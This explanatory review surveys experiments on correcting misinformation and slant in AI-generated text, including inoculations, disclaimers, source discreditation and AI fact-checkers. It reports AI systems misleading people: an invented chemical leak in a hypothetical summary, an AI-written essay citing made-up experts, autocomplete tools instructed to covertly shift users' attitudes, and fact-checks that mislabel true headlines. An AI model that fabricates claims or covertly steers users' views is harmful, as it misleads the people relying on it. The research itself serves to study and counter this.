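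The first experiment used three messages. Two were shown before the article, a passage praising AI and a 174-word inoculation explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and make false claims. The third, shown after the article, was the disclaimer from ChatGPT's website, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

In the second experiment, one group read a longer, 301-word inoculation describing how AI tools invent statistics, quotes and experts, the same devices the article used. Another group read a 77-word correction after the article, and the last group received both. The correction stated that a fact-check had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect. It also included critics' objections to trickle-down economics, such as that it mostly benefits the wealthy and creates few jobs. But it didn't mention Professor Roberts or address the seven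 arguments individually.

After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated seven statements from 0 to 10, such as the claim that tax cuts for companies and high earners would ultimately benefit society as a whole. Their average rating measured how much they relied on the article. Eight more statements measured their trust in AI-generated information in general.

### How much of the article's effect remained

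The article persuaded readers even when they knew an AI had written it. When ChatGPT was named as the author, the effect was about 0.64 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second, calculated from the published test statistics. The effect was 70% and 78% as large, respectively, when a human was named, though chance could explain both differences.

Spearing and colleagues did not calculate retained shares, but their results allow an estimate. They published an F value for each comparison between two groups. F is the squared difference between the groups' averages, divided by a measure of random variation. The groups were almost equal in size and the researchers used the same measure of variation throughout, so the square root of F is proportional to the difference itself. For the correction, F was 12.05 when they compared corrected readers with the control group, and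 37.51 when they compared uncorrected readers with the control group. The retained share is therefore

R = √12.05 / √37.51 = 3.47 / 6.12 = 57%

If the method is sound, the difference between uncorrected and corrected readers should be 6.12 − 3.47 = 2.65 in the same units. The published F value for that comparison was 6.98, and its square root is 2.64.

| Message added to the article | Experiment | Retained share | Approximate 95% interval |
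|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, after | First | 90% | 52% to 145% |
| Short inoculation, before | First | 89% | 52% to 145% |
| Longer inoculation, before | Second | 70% | 42% to 103% |
| Correction, after | Second | 57% | 28% to 87% |
| Longer inoculation and correction | Second | 24% | −10% to 52% |

The intervals are so wide that the table supports only a few firm conclusions. The correction helped, but some of the article's influence remained. The combination helped more than either part alone. The disclaimer had no detectable effect, although the study can't rule out that it removed as much as half of the article's influence.

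The paper's abstract describes the combination as eliminating the influence entirely, which is too strong. The remaining effect was not statistically distinguishable from either zero or half of the original effect.

On its own, the inoculation removed about 30% of the effect and the correction about 43%. Together they removed 76%, close to the sum of the two. This suggests that the longer inoculation may have had the same modest benefit with or without a correction, but that the study had too few people to detect the benefit of inoculation alone. That explanation is simpler than one of the paper's interpretations, that the inoculation worked only when a correction backed it up.

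The same caution applies to comparing the correction with the inoculation. Only the correction significantly reduced reliance on the article compared with no message, but the difference between the correction and the inoculation was not significant (p = .41). A Bayesian test, which weighs the evidence for and against a difference, favoured no difference by about five to one.

### Less trust in AI, but similar conclusions

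The inoculation had a clearer effect on trust. In the first experiment, it lowered general trust in AI-generated information by about 0.43 standard deviations but reliance on the article by only 0.07, so readers trusted AI less but relied on what it wrote hardly less. In the second, the figures were 0.38 and 0.25, a difference small enough to be mostly noise.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers became more suspicious but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the arguments. Someone who has just learned that AI tools invent experts still can't tell by reading whether Professor Roberts exists. Participants could have searched for his name, but they had little reason to do so in a ten-minute survey. The researchers also suggest that people may have thought the warning didn't apply to them because they expected to notice any misinformation.

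### Limits of the 57% figure

The correction included arguments against trickle-down economics, which the control group never read. Some of the drop in agreement may therefore have come from those arguments rather than from readers discarding what the article had told them. If so, a fair baseline would be lower, and more than 57% of the article's influence remained. A group that read the arguments without the article would have shown whether this happened.

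Other features of the study probably made the correction look weaker than it could be. The correction was vague about which claims were false, and 77 words is short for countering seven persuasive arguments. It reduced reliance by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.82 that Spearing and colleagues cite from the 2018 meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy. The questions were also a demanding test, because they asked whether a policy was wise, and a reader can reject the article's evidence and still like tax cuts. The study did not ask whether participants still believed in the 30% rise in patent filings, a belief that a correction might easily have changed.

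Unlike this article, an AI summary restates a source. Whoever corrects the summary can point to the passage it got wrong, and readers can check that passage for themselves. An essay in favour of an economic theory has no such passage. On the other hand, participants read the correction immediately after the article and answered the questions within minutes. A reader who sees a correction three days after a news digest may not remember the digest, and many readers won't see the correction at all.

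### Before or after

The experiment with the journalist and the blogger suggested that information given after a claim comes too late to help much. Other studies have compared messages given before and after misinformation more directly, and in most of them the messages given after worked slightly better.

*Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024) tested 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Each person read one misleading article that claimed, for example, that the planet hadn't warmed since 1998 or that the COVID-19 vaccine didn't work. Some people read a warning about common misleading techniques before the article (a prebunk), and others read a correction after it (a debunk).

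The prebunks and debunks each roughly halved the odds of strongly agreeing with the false claim. Agreement and the intention to share the article approvingly were each about three percentage points less common after a debunk than after a prebunk. The two messages lowered the article's credibility equally. However, the debunks contained everything in the prebunks plus a rebuttal of the specific claim, and Bruns and colleagues acknowledge that this extra content may explain the debunks' small advantage. Everyone in the study read a misleading article, so there is no baseline for calculating how much of the article's effect remained after a correction.

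To isolate the effect of timing, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) kept the content of the corrections the same in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*. In two experiments, 2,683 people judged the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Depending on their group, they saw the tag "true" or "false" just before, alongside or just after each headline, or saw no tags. A week later, they judged the same headlines without tags.

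People who saw the tags after the headlines misjudged 25.3% fewer headlines than those who saw no tags. When the tags appeared alongside the headlines, the reduction was 8.6%. Tags shown before the headlines made little difference, with errors rising 6.6% in one experiment and falling 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues think that a tag shown after a judgement works as feedback, which makes it easier to remember. They also think that people who already know a headline is false may barely take in the headline.

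Those percentages combine true and false headlines, and only the false ones resemble a distorted summary. For false headlines, tags lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale when shown afterwards and by 0.08 when shown alongside, a difference that could be chance. The large advantage of showing tags afterwards came mainly from people remembering which headlines were true. The study suggests that a bare "false" tag works poorly when shown in advance if people need to remember it a week later. This doesn't contradict the deepfake experiments, where a specific warning helped viewers, because they made their judgments soon after reading it.

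Memory probably mattered more here than in the experiment with the journalist and the blogger. Participants here had to remember 36 verdicts on unrelated headlines for a week, while participants there followed one story for less than an hour. The timing of a correction may therefore matter differently for a ten-item news digest than for a long summary of a single event.

Two further projects had different results on whether it is better to warn people before they see a false claim or correct it afterwards. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, criticise researchers for concentrating on whether people find a claim accurate and neglecting its effect on their attitudes and intentions. *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don’t Always Matter* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, reports that political misinformation had less of this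 effect after a debunk than after a forewarning. But in a study of false claims about election fraud by Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, prebunking had somewhat more durable effects than corrections from credible sources in the United States, and more consistent effects in Brazil. These prebunks explained how officials keep elections secure, which gave readers specific facts to set against the false claims, whereas the inoculation about AI gave its readers no comparable facts about tax cuts.

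A message's content seems to matter more than its timing. Operators of AI summaries also have less choice about timing than these experiments suggest, because an operator that knows about an error before someone opens the summary can fix the text instead of attaching a warning. Specific corrections are therefore mainly for people who have already read the faulty version, and only general advice makes sense beforehand. An operator can use both, as with the most successful group in the trickle-down study. But participants in that group read 301 words about AI's weaknesses just before the article, and few people would read that much before a search overview.

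### Discrediting the source afterwards

A correction can also try to discredit the source of a claim. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, gave 292 Americans five invented news stories. In one, a health researcher claimed that a blood pressure drug also relieved the symptoms of menopause. Some participants then read that a gynaecologist had called the claim entirely false, and others that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker. Each participant read the five stories in five different versions, and the researchers varied which story appeared in which version.

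| What followed the false claim | Average reliance (0 to 10) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.87 | 100% |
| Attack on the source | 5.17 | 38% |
| Correction | 4.62 | 18% |
| Both | 4.17 | 2% |
| (Story without the false claim) | 4.11 | |

The attack on the source worked quite well without rebutting the claim, unlike the inoculation against AI. It gave readers a reason to distrust one person on one subject, while the inoculation concerned a whole technology. But every message in the study, including the attacks on the source, also told readers to disregard the original claim, so the test did not isolate the effect of discrediting the source. In the experiment with the journalist and the blogger, by contrast, people who learned late about a reporter's record had to decide for themselves what to do with that information.

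Even the plain correction left only 18%, compared with 57% for the trickle-down article. Here each story contained a single false claim, the correction addressed it directly, and readers had no earlier opinions about an invented drug. Participants also read several versions in a row, so some may have realised what the researchers wanted. It would be a mistake to expect 2% or 18% from corrections of real summaries, but the contrast suggests that precision helps.

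A second experiment, with 564 people, compared attacks on individuals with attacks on media outlets. After readers learned that the source had a history of false claims, 30% of the misinformation's effect remained when the source was a person and 42% when it was an outlet, a significant difference. Revealing a conflict of interest left about 44% for a person and 37% for an outlet. People may expect an outlet that publishes thousands of items to get some of them wrong, and they presumably expect the same of an AI summariser. If so, telling readers that a summariser often makes mistakes would give them only a weak reason to discard a particular summary. A conflict of interest would be a stronger reason, for example if the operator of the waterworks summary owned a rival paint company. However, it only applies to distortion that someone had a motive to produce.

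Learning of an outlet's poor record also made participants less inclined to believe its new claims, with ratings falling from 5.89 to 4.63. That is useful against a source that often lies, but with a summariser that is usually right, it can make readers doubt accurate summaries, as a general warning can.

### Saying why the summary was wrong

*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) found no detectable benefit from adding an explanation of how the error arose to a correction. The 365 participants read the warehouse fire story as a series of tweets. Some then learned only that the claim about paint and gas was false, while others also learned that it came from a lie or an honest mistake. Uncorrected readers referred to the paint and gas about three times as often as corrected ones.

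A second experiment gave the same result and added a story about a van crash, which an early report blamed on a drunk driver. Of those who received the plain correction, 65% in the fire story remembered it and still used the false cause at least once, compared with 22% in the crash story. People may have stopped blaming the drunk driver because other reasons for a crash come easily to mind. The fire story also listed "flammable substances" among the common causes of industrial fires, which probably made the paint and gas harder to forget. Each group had only about 20 people, so neither percentage is precise.

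These results don't rule out a modest benefit. In the larger experiment, the correction that mentioned a mistake could have reduced references to the false cause by as much as 44% compared with the plain one, or increased them by 32%. When Ecker and colleagues added a conflict of interest to a correction, the retained share fell by 16 percentage points, and Connor Desai and Reimers could easily have missed an improvement of that size. But if there is room for only one extra sentence, explaining what caused the event is a better use of it than explaining what caused the error, given how much learning about the arson helped in the original warehouse experiments.

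### Two corrections for the waterworks summary

A weak correction might look like this:

> Our recent AI summary about the town waterworks contained inaccurate information. Some of its statements were misleading. We apologise for the error.

A reader who remembers the summary can't tell whether the mistake concerned the fish, the solvent or the year of the fine. The notice resembles the vaguest part of the trickle-down correction, and it leaves the leak as the only explanation for the dead fish. A stronger version would be:

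> On Wednesday, our AI summary wrongly blamed a chemical leak for the dead fish at the town waterworks. The fish died because a week of heat had left the river short of oxygen, according to a biologist at the utility. A laboratory found traces of solvent, but too little to harm fish or people. Inspectors checked the paint factory and found no leak. Our summariser added the leak, which the newspaper had not reported. The original report is available here.

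The opening sentence repeats the false claim so that readers know which belief to change. This seems to help, as in the bushfire experiment. In a pilot for *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025), belief in false headlines fell more when a correction repeated the false detail, whether or not the true detail followed.

The heat then replaces the leak as the cause. The sentence about solvent matters because readers may remember that a laboratory found some, which the heat doesn't explain. Without this sentence, they might reasonably conclude that the leak was real and the correction was a cover-up.

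The sentence about the inspectors addresses a conclusion that many readers will have drawn themselves. *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, by van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), reports two experiments on such conclusions, with 263 and 429 people. In the first, participants read about a fictional fraud, and half of them then read a correction. Corrections reduced belief in the false story more than they reduced beliefs about the accused person's character, and the second experiment found the same with several correction formats. A company can be careless even if it didn't cause this leak, and the researchers point out that a correction often doesn't logically address such wider conclusions.

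For the same reason, even the stronger notice would probably reduce belief in the leak more than it would repair the factory's reputation. In the Amsterdam thesis, strong explanatory corrections lowered belief in a false claim more than they improved the negative attitudes it had caused. The operator could also praise the factory's recent safety record, if it is good, but would then be starting to argue the factory's case.

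The stronger correction is also about twice as long as the summary. People who chose a summary to save time may read only the first line or two of the correction, so the error and the true cause have to come first.

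## Correcting slant when no single sentence is false

Both corrections of the waterworks summary had an error to withdraw, because the summariser had invented a chemical leak. Suppose it had avoided that mistake and described the solvent properly:

> The town waterworks has closed its river intake after staff found dead fish. A laboratory found traces of solvent, too little to harm fish or people. Residents blame the paint factory upstream, which paid a fine in 2009.

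Every sentence now agrees with the newspaper report, except that "some" is missing before "residents". Many readers will still suspect the factory, because the summary mentions no other possible cause, such as the heat, and leaves out the fact that inspectors found no leak.

A slanted summary can lead readers to infer that a factory killed fish, even if it never says so. An operator who wants to correct the slant then has no false sentence to retract, and readers may not remember that the summary led them to that conclusion.

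A notice that the summary was one-sided wouldn't help much either, because it doesn't supply what was missing. Imagine a reader who puts the chance of a leak at the factory at 40%. Inspectors would miss a real leak one time in five, say, and would never report a leak that wasn't there. A reader who learns of the clean inspection can update the odds:

(0.40 / 0.60) × 0.2 = 0.13

That corresponds to a probability of about 12%. A reader told only that the summary was unfair to the factory knows which way to adjust, but not how far.

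The correction also shouldn't remove all suspicion, since people who read the whole newspaper report know about the fine too.

### Stated and implied claims

Psychologists disagree about whether people find it harder to give up a conclusion they drew themselves. Rich and Zaragoza (2016), in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, compared news stories that stated a false cause with stories that only hinted at it. Corrections reduced reliance on the false cause in both cases, but much less when the story had only hinted. The difference remained when the correction gave an alternative explanation, which usually helps a lot. Readers who saw only the hint didn't disbelieve the correction any more than the others did, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. They may have accepted the correction without connecting it to their own conclusion.

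Tay, Hurlstone and colleagues expected the same result in *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* but didn't find it. Their 735 American participants read about fair trade, a scheme that guarantees farmers a minimum price. One article insinuated that middlemen pocket the money. It raised the question of who benefits most and mentioned an executive at a fair-trade organisation who had bought several houses. Another article added outright false claims, such as that up to 95% of the extra money goes to bureaucracy and intermediaries. A control group read a neutral description.

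Some participants also read a detailed rebuttal, either before or after the misleading article. It said the claim about middlemen was untrue, cited a large study of producers and explained how fake experts and anecdotes mislead people. The table shows how many standard deviations each group's answers were from the control group's, and the retained shares calculated from those differences.

| Article | No rebuttal | Rebuttal before | Rebuttal after | Retained share, before | Retained share, after |
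|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insinuation only | 1.39 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 39% | 19% |
| Insinuation and false claims | 1.54 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 47% | 44% |

The insinuation appears easier to correct, but the difference between the two articles could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a thorough rebuttal can remove most of an insinuation's effect.

Tay and colleagues think their rebuttal succeeded because it was much more detailed than the one-line denials in the earlier work. It also stated the insinuated claim outright, which gave readers a definite statement to reject. The operator of the waterworks summary could do the same by writing that inspectors found no evidence against the factory. But some readers may never have suspected the factory, and the correction would introduce the suspicion to them.

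A slanted summary may also be harder to rebut than this article was. The article's rhetorical questions made its message obvious, whereas the waterworks summary only mentions a fine alongside dead fish.

### Biased suggestions in a writing tool

The largest test of warnings about slanted AI text is *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays about public issues, some using an autocomplete tool that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

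Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal. When the participant typed "In my view," the tool suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A fact-checker couldn't simply mark this as false, since it is one side of a legal argument.

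In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests in education. Some used an AI autocomplete tool that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which they could accept with the tab key. A control group wrote without help, and another group read the AI's arguments as a list and then wrote without the tool.

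People who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Relative to the length of the scale, this shift was somewhat larger than the one produced by the one-sided search summaries. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions. The list had a weaker effect than the tool.

Few people noticed the slant. About three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most said the tool had not influenced them.

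The second experiment, with 1,097 people, used a newer model and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier so they could track how each person's views changed. Some participants read a warning about the tool's bias before writing, while others learned of the bias immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions ("nothing helped", co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

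That may overstate the result slightly. The experiment needed at least four groups, so they averaged at most about 275 people each. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.17 points. The experiment could therefore have missed the effect of a message that removed a third of a half-point shift, but it would almost certainly have detected the effect of one that removed most of it.

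### What carries over to reading

Participants in these experiments were writing, which probably made the bias harder to undo. Williams-Ceci offers three possible reasons for the shift. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, they may have inferred their opinions from their own essays, or the tool's arguments may have come to mind more easily when the survey began.

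The first two explanations require people to have written something, and only the last applies fully to readers. A warning might work better for someone who skims a slanted search overview, because they have no essay to stay consistent with. The weaker effect of the list suggests that reading alone has less influence.

The shift among people who accepted no suggestions is limited evidence that exposure alone is enough. These people still wrote essays while the suggestions appeared, and they may have borrowed ideas without pressing the tab key. They also chose not to accept the suggestions, so they may have differed from other users to begin with.

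Many people do write from summaries, though. An employee might turn a slanted meeting summary into a memo, or a student might base an essay on a search overview. The autocomplete result may apply fairly well to them, and a notice sent after they finish writing may come too late. Naaman writes down personal thoughts before asking an AI for help, a sensible precaution that the experiments didn't test.

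The content of the messages matters as much as the writing task. Participants learned that the tool was biased, but apparently not which arguments it had left out. The result therefore shows that a notice about slant is weak, but a correction that supplied the other side might have worked better. The partisan warning about ChatGPT did weaken persuasion, but people learned from it that the chatbot favoured the party they opposed, and they could see that it was arguing with them. An autocomplete tool that finishes someone's own sentence is much less obviously arguing against them.

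Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion. In a summary, the operator would put a note beside the sentence about the fine to tell readers that inspectors had since cleared the factory, but might as well add that to the summary itself.

### Attitudes that outlast the facts

Studies of false claims give another reason to expect that slant will be hard to correct. Van Huijstee and colleagues found in experiments about a fictional fraud that corrections reversed belief in the claim more easily than the conclusions people had drawn from it. Those conclusions included overall evaluations of the accused person, which the researchers began measuring in the second experiment, with Dutch adults.

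The evidence in a slanted summary is true, so a correction can't remove it as it would a false claim. It can only correct the conclusion readers drew from that evidence.

In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found a similar separation between facts and attitudes in politics. In three experiments, negative information about politicians continued to affect attitudes after a correction discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson's 2014 dissertation of the same name reports that the effect persists even when people fully believe the correction.

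The dissertation describes two ways this can happen. In an affective echo, the accusation leaves a stronger impression than its correction, largely without the person noticing. Affective echoes occurred regardless of party. In a cognitive echo, the person knows the claim is false but reasons that other bad things about the politician are more likely to be true. Cognitive echoes occurred more often when the claim fitted the person's existing political views.

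A cognitive echo is sometimes reasonable, for instance if false accusations tend to target people with a poor record. A slanted summary should give a careful reader much less reason for one. A reader who learns that the summariser left out the inspectors knows that it omitted evidence in the factory's favour, and should suspect that it omitted more. An affective echo would be harder to avoid, because the reader may not know where the bad impression came from.

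Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, tracked such impressions for several days. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that the experiment took place in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

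Viewers found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, yet thought less of both politicians after watching the deepfakes. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, who had started with a good opinion of them. Americans who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi, although they didn't find it any more believable.

Some participants read a fact-check straight after the video. It further lowered their belief in the footage but did not improve the politician's reputation. A media literacy warning before the video had almost no effect on either. Most of the damage had faded by the final survey, five days after the first, so there would have been little left to correct at that point. In an actual campaign, though, opponents would keep repeating the message.

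The fact-check's content may be part of the reason. Petrova describes it as a point-by-point refutation of the statements in the videos. A viewer could learn from it that a claim about immigrants is wrong without learning that Buma never made the claim. The videos were complete fabrications, unlike a text with no false sentences, but they produced the same gap between belief and attitude as the belief echoes.

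Correcting flattering information may cause a different problem. *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don’t Always Matter* reports that negative misinformation about COVID-19 stayed persuasive after a correction, whereas corrected positive misinformation left people with a lower opinion of what it had praised than they had before reading it (a negative retained share). If slant works the same way, a company whose summariser flatters its products could lose more from the correction than it gained from the slant.

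### Supplying the other half

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment that gave people the missing material itself. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 Americans read about a fictional school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay open and hope for rain, or merge with another. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The other participants read the neutral fact and only one side's arguments. Although a person wrote the articles, leaving out one side's arguments is close to slant by omission in an AI summary.

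In the control group, 55% recommended a merger, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against. People who had read half the arguments considered their information just as adequate as the control group did, and they were slightly more confident in their recommendations. Readers of a slanted summary are therefore unlikely to look for what it omitted.

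Half of the readers who had seen only one side then received a second article with the remaining arguments and could change their recommendation. The researchers expected them to keep their first recommendation, and most did (64% of those who had started with the case for merging and 68% of those who had started with the case against). Even so, both groups ended up recommending a merger about as often as the control group.

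Many people would have made the same recommendation with all the arguments in front of them, so correcting the slant didn't require everyone to switch. Bringing the pro-merger readers from 88% down to 55% required 33 in every 100 to switch, and 36 did. Among the other readers, 32 in every 100 had to switch, and 32 did. If nearly all of those who switched moved away from the side they had read first, almost none of the slant's effect remained.

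Nobody told these readers that the first article was biased. Reading the missing arguments was enough to shift their views, whereas in the autocomplete experiment a notice of bias without the arguments had no measurable effect. The two results are hard to compare directly because the topics and tasks were so different. The school was invented, so participants had no earlier opinions about it. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that people in a well-known study of capital punishment kept their views when they read opposing evidence. The second article was also as prominent as the first and came straight after it, which is true of few corrections.

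### Choosing a remedy

An operator could follow a slanted summary with a balanced one, the passages it left out, or a summary from the opposite side. No published experiment appears to have compared these remedies among people who had already read a slanted AI summary, so the choice depends on indirect evidence.

Researchers have tested neutral wording mainly as a replacement for slanted text. Rony (2025), in *When News Headlines Go Wrong*, showed 399 people either misleading headlines that contained no outright falsehood or rewritten versions of them. The rewrites added a note of uncertainty, restored missing context or removed emotional language. They improved readers' understanding and made the headlines more credible without making them less engaging. Removing emotional language worked particularly well.

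Results for partisan news are more mixed. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports two experiments with AI-written neutral versions. In one, readers were more receptive to news from the opposing side. In the other, the rewriting had no detectable effect on human readers, although language models simulating them responded strongly. A developer who tested a balanced summary only on simulated readers could therefore badly overestimate its benefit.

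These experiments support fixing a slanted summary for future readers. They don't show how a balanced version affects someone who has already read the slanted one, because each participant saw only one version of a text. A balanced summary sent afterwards would also repeat much of what the reader already knows, so they could easily miss the sentence about the inspectors.

The omitted passages are shorter and easier to check, since readers can find them in the source. For the waterworks, two sentences would do:

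> Our summary on Wednesday left out two facts from the newspaper report. Inspectors checked the paint factory on Tuesday and found no leak, and a biologist at the utility said that heat had killed the fish.

But the missing material has to reach the reader directly, and a link to the source alone would probably do less than the two sentences above. In the search experiment, the results that a one-sided summary ignored were on the same page, and attitudes still shifted. Even people who read the whole text can come away with the wrong emphasis. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave students articles whose headlines stressed a secondary point. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* reports that these students answered 46% of questions about the articles correctly, compared with 58% for students who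 saw a more fitting headline.

A summary from the opposite side has the best indirect support, because the second article about the school was more or less such a summary. The operator can also produce one easily by running the summariser again with the instructions reversed. However, it works well only when the evidence is evenly divided, as the researchers had arranged for the school. Raw milk has some claimed benefits and some well-documented dangers, so two summaries of equal length would make the case for drinking it look stronger than it is. At the waterworks, a summary in the factory's favour might leave out the old fine and give readers a second slanted account to reconcile with the first.

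Showing readers the omitted passages therefore seems best when a summary leaves out a few decisive facts, and showing them an opposing summary seems best when the original ignores one side of a real dispute. Either way, someone first has to decide that the summary is slanted, which is often a matter of opinion. In another part of Rony's dissertation, six journalists assessed language models' explanations of why headlines were misleading. The models did well on headlines that people agreed about but often faltered on ambiguous ones.

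Researchers could test correction directly with the mock search pages about raw milk and the other topics. Some participants would see a one-sided summary, followed by either a notice of bias, the omitted points or the opposing summary. Researchers would then compare their attitudes with those of people who saw no summary or only the slanted one. The test would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correction that leaves half of the summary's effect from one that leaves none.

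## Corrections written by an AI, and how long corrections last

An operator with thousands of faulty summaries is unlikely to pay people to write every correction. The cheapest option is to generate them with the language model that wrote the summaries, or a similar one. For these corrections to work, readers would have to believe text from a system much like the one that misled them, and still remember the corrections weeks later.

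### A chatbot that corrects its own mistake

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that worked a common health myth into the conversation, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, Drew corrected the mistake for a third of the participants. The rest got the correction from a web page or a second chatbot, Dr. Kerry.

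Belief in the myth fell by 2.8 points on a seven-point scale after Drew's own correction, 3.0 after Dr. Kerry's and 2.6 after the web page. The paper calls the three equally effective, but with at most 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a half-point difference. Still, there was no sign that people dismissed a correction because it came from the system that had made the error.

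The source of the correction had more effect on what people thought of Drew, the chatbot. They rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and about 4.8 when the correction came from elsewhere. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction does not damage a chatbot's credibility. However, they measured credibility only at the end, so Drew may have lost some trust in every group.

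An operator therefore has a selfish reason to issue its own corrections. The benefit to readers is less clear, because a summariser that regains their trust but keeps making mistakes will mislead them more easily. Drew also asked people for their reasons and then challenged them with evidence, which a short notice under a summary can't do.

### A fact-checker that is right 67% or 97% of the time

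*Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of corrections on a politically divisive topic, with 1,372 participants by the paper's count. All of them read that a drop in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years, a claim that suits supporters of gun control. A correction attributed to an AI fact-checker then stated that gun ownership hadn't changed.

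In the first study, 302 people estimated the checker's accuracy before they saw its verdict. Their average estimate was 70%, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers also combined people's views on gun control and their general politics into a seven-point measure of their stance. After the correction, each extra point in favour of gun control was associated with 0.29 points more belief in the false claim, on a scale from −3 to 3. General trust in AI made no reliable difference.

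In the second study, 1,072 people learned right after the correction that the checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. The higher figure lowered belief in the claim by about half a point. It also weakened the link between people's stance and their belief, from 0.43 points of belief per point of stance to 0.28.

Amaddio and colleagues interpret the link as bias, but supporters of gun control may have found the claim more plausible to begin with. A correction that halved everyone's belief would still leave supporters believing the claim more than opponents did. Neither study had a group that saw no correction, so neither can settle this. In the team's earlier studies, about 1,500 people read the claim without a correction, and their belief in the claim correlated at .44 with their attitudes to gun control. The correlation was .34 after a correction from the 67% checker and .23 after one from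 the 97% checker, so even the weaker correction seems to have narrowed the gap between the two sides.

A perfectly rational reader would also rely more on prior belief when the checker is poor. Imagine a supporter who gives the claim an 80% chance of being true and an opponent who gives it 20%. A checker that is right 67% of the time, for true and false claims alike, then calls it false:

Supporter: (0.80 / 0.20) × (0.33 / 0.67) = 1.97, or a probability of 66%

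Opponent: (0.20 / 0.80) × (0.33 / 0.67) = 0.12, or a probability of 11%

They remain 55 points apart. With a 97% checker, the same calculation gives 11% and 1%, a gap of only 10 points. In the experiment, the 97% figure weakened the influence of people's stance by only about a third. Many participants probably didn't believe the figure, since they rated the 97% checker's reliability at 4.99 out of 7 and the 67% checker's at 4.53.

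An operator could publish its checker's accuracy, but this helps only if the figure is high and readers believe it. Readers may be less likely to believe a company that has just admitted to inventing a chemical leak.

### Right and wrong verdicts on headlines

Participants in those studies saw only correct verdicts. Real checkers also make mistakes, and an early experiment showed how much these can matter. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, gave 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5 below each headline.

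ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it recognised only 3 of the 20 true ones, calling 4 false and being unsure about 13. Its verdicts did not improve people's discernment, the difference between the shares of true and false headlines that they believed. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, although this figure is based on only two headlines.

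That model is now outdated. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.1, which could search the web. Their 705 American participants rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each with a chatbot and rated it again. The researchers had given the chatbots left-leaning or right-leaning sources and instructions, but this made little difference to how far participants followed the chatbots.

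| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust, two experiments |
|---|---|---|
| True | Correct | +0.93 and +1.09 |
| True | Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 |
| False | Correct | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| False | Wrong | +0.45 and +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict did about as much harm as a correct one did good. The chatbots therefore helped because they were right more often than wrong, correctly judging between 80% and 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline.

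These rates are weak evidence of how well a model would correct summaries. The chatbots were instructed to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and all the false headlines came from such sites, so the chatbots could often find the answer by searching. There will be no published fact-check of yesterday's waterworks summary, but a model can compare that summary with the newspaper report, which is easier than investigating a political rumour. If the model wrongly "corrects" an accurate summary, the table suggests that many readers will believe the correction.

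### Better judgements with the AI, but not without it

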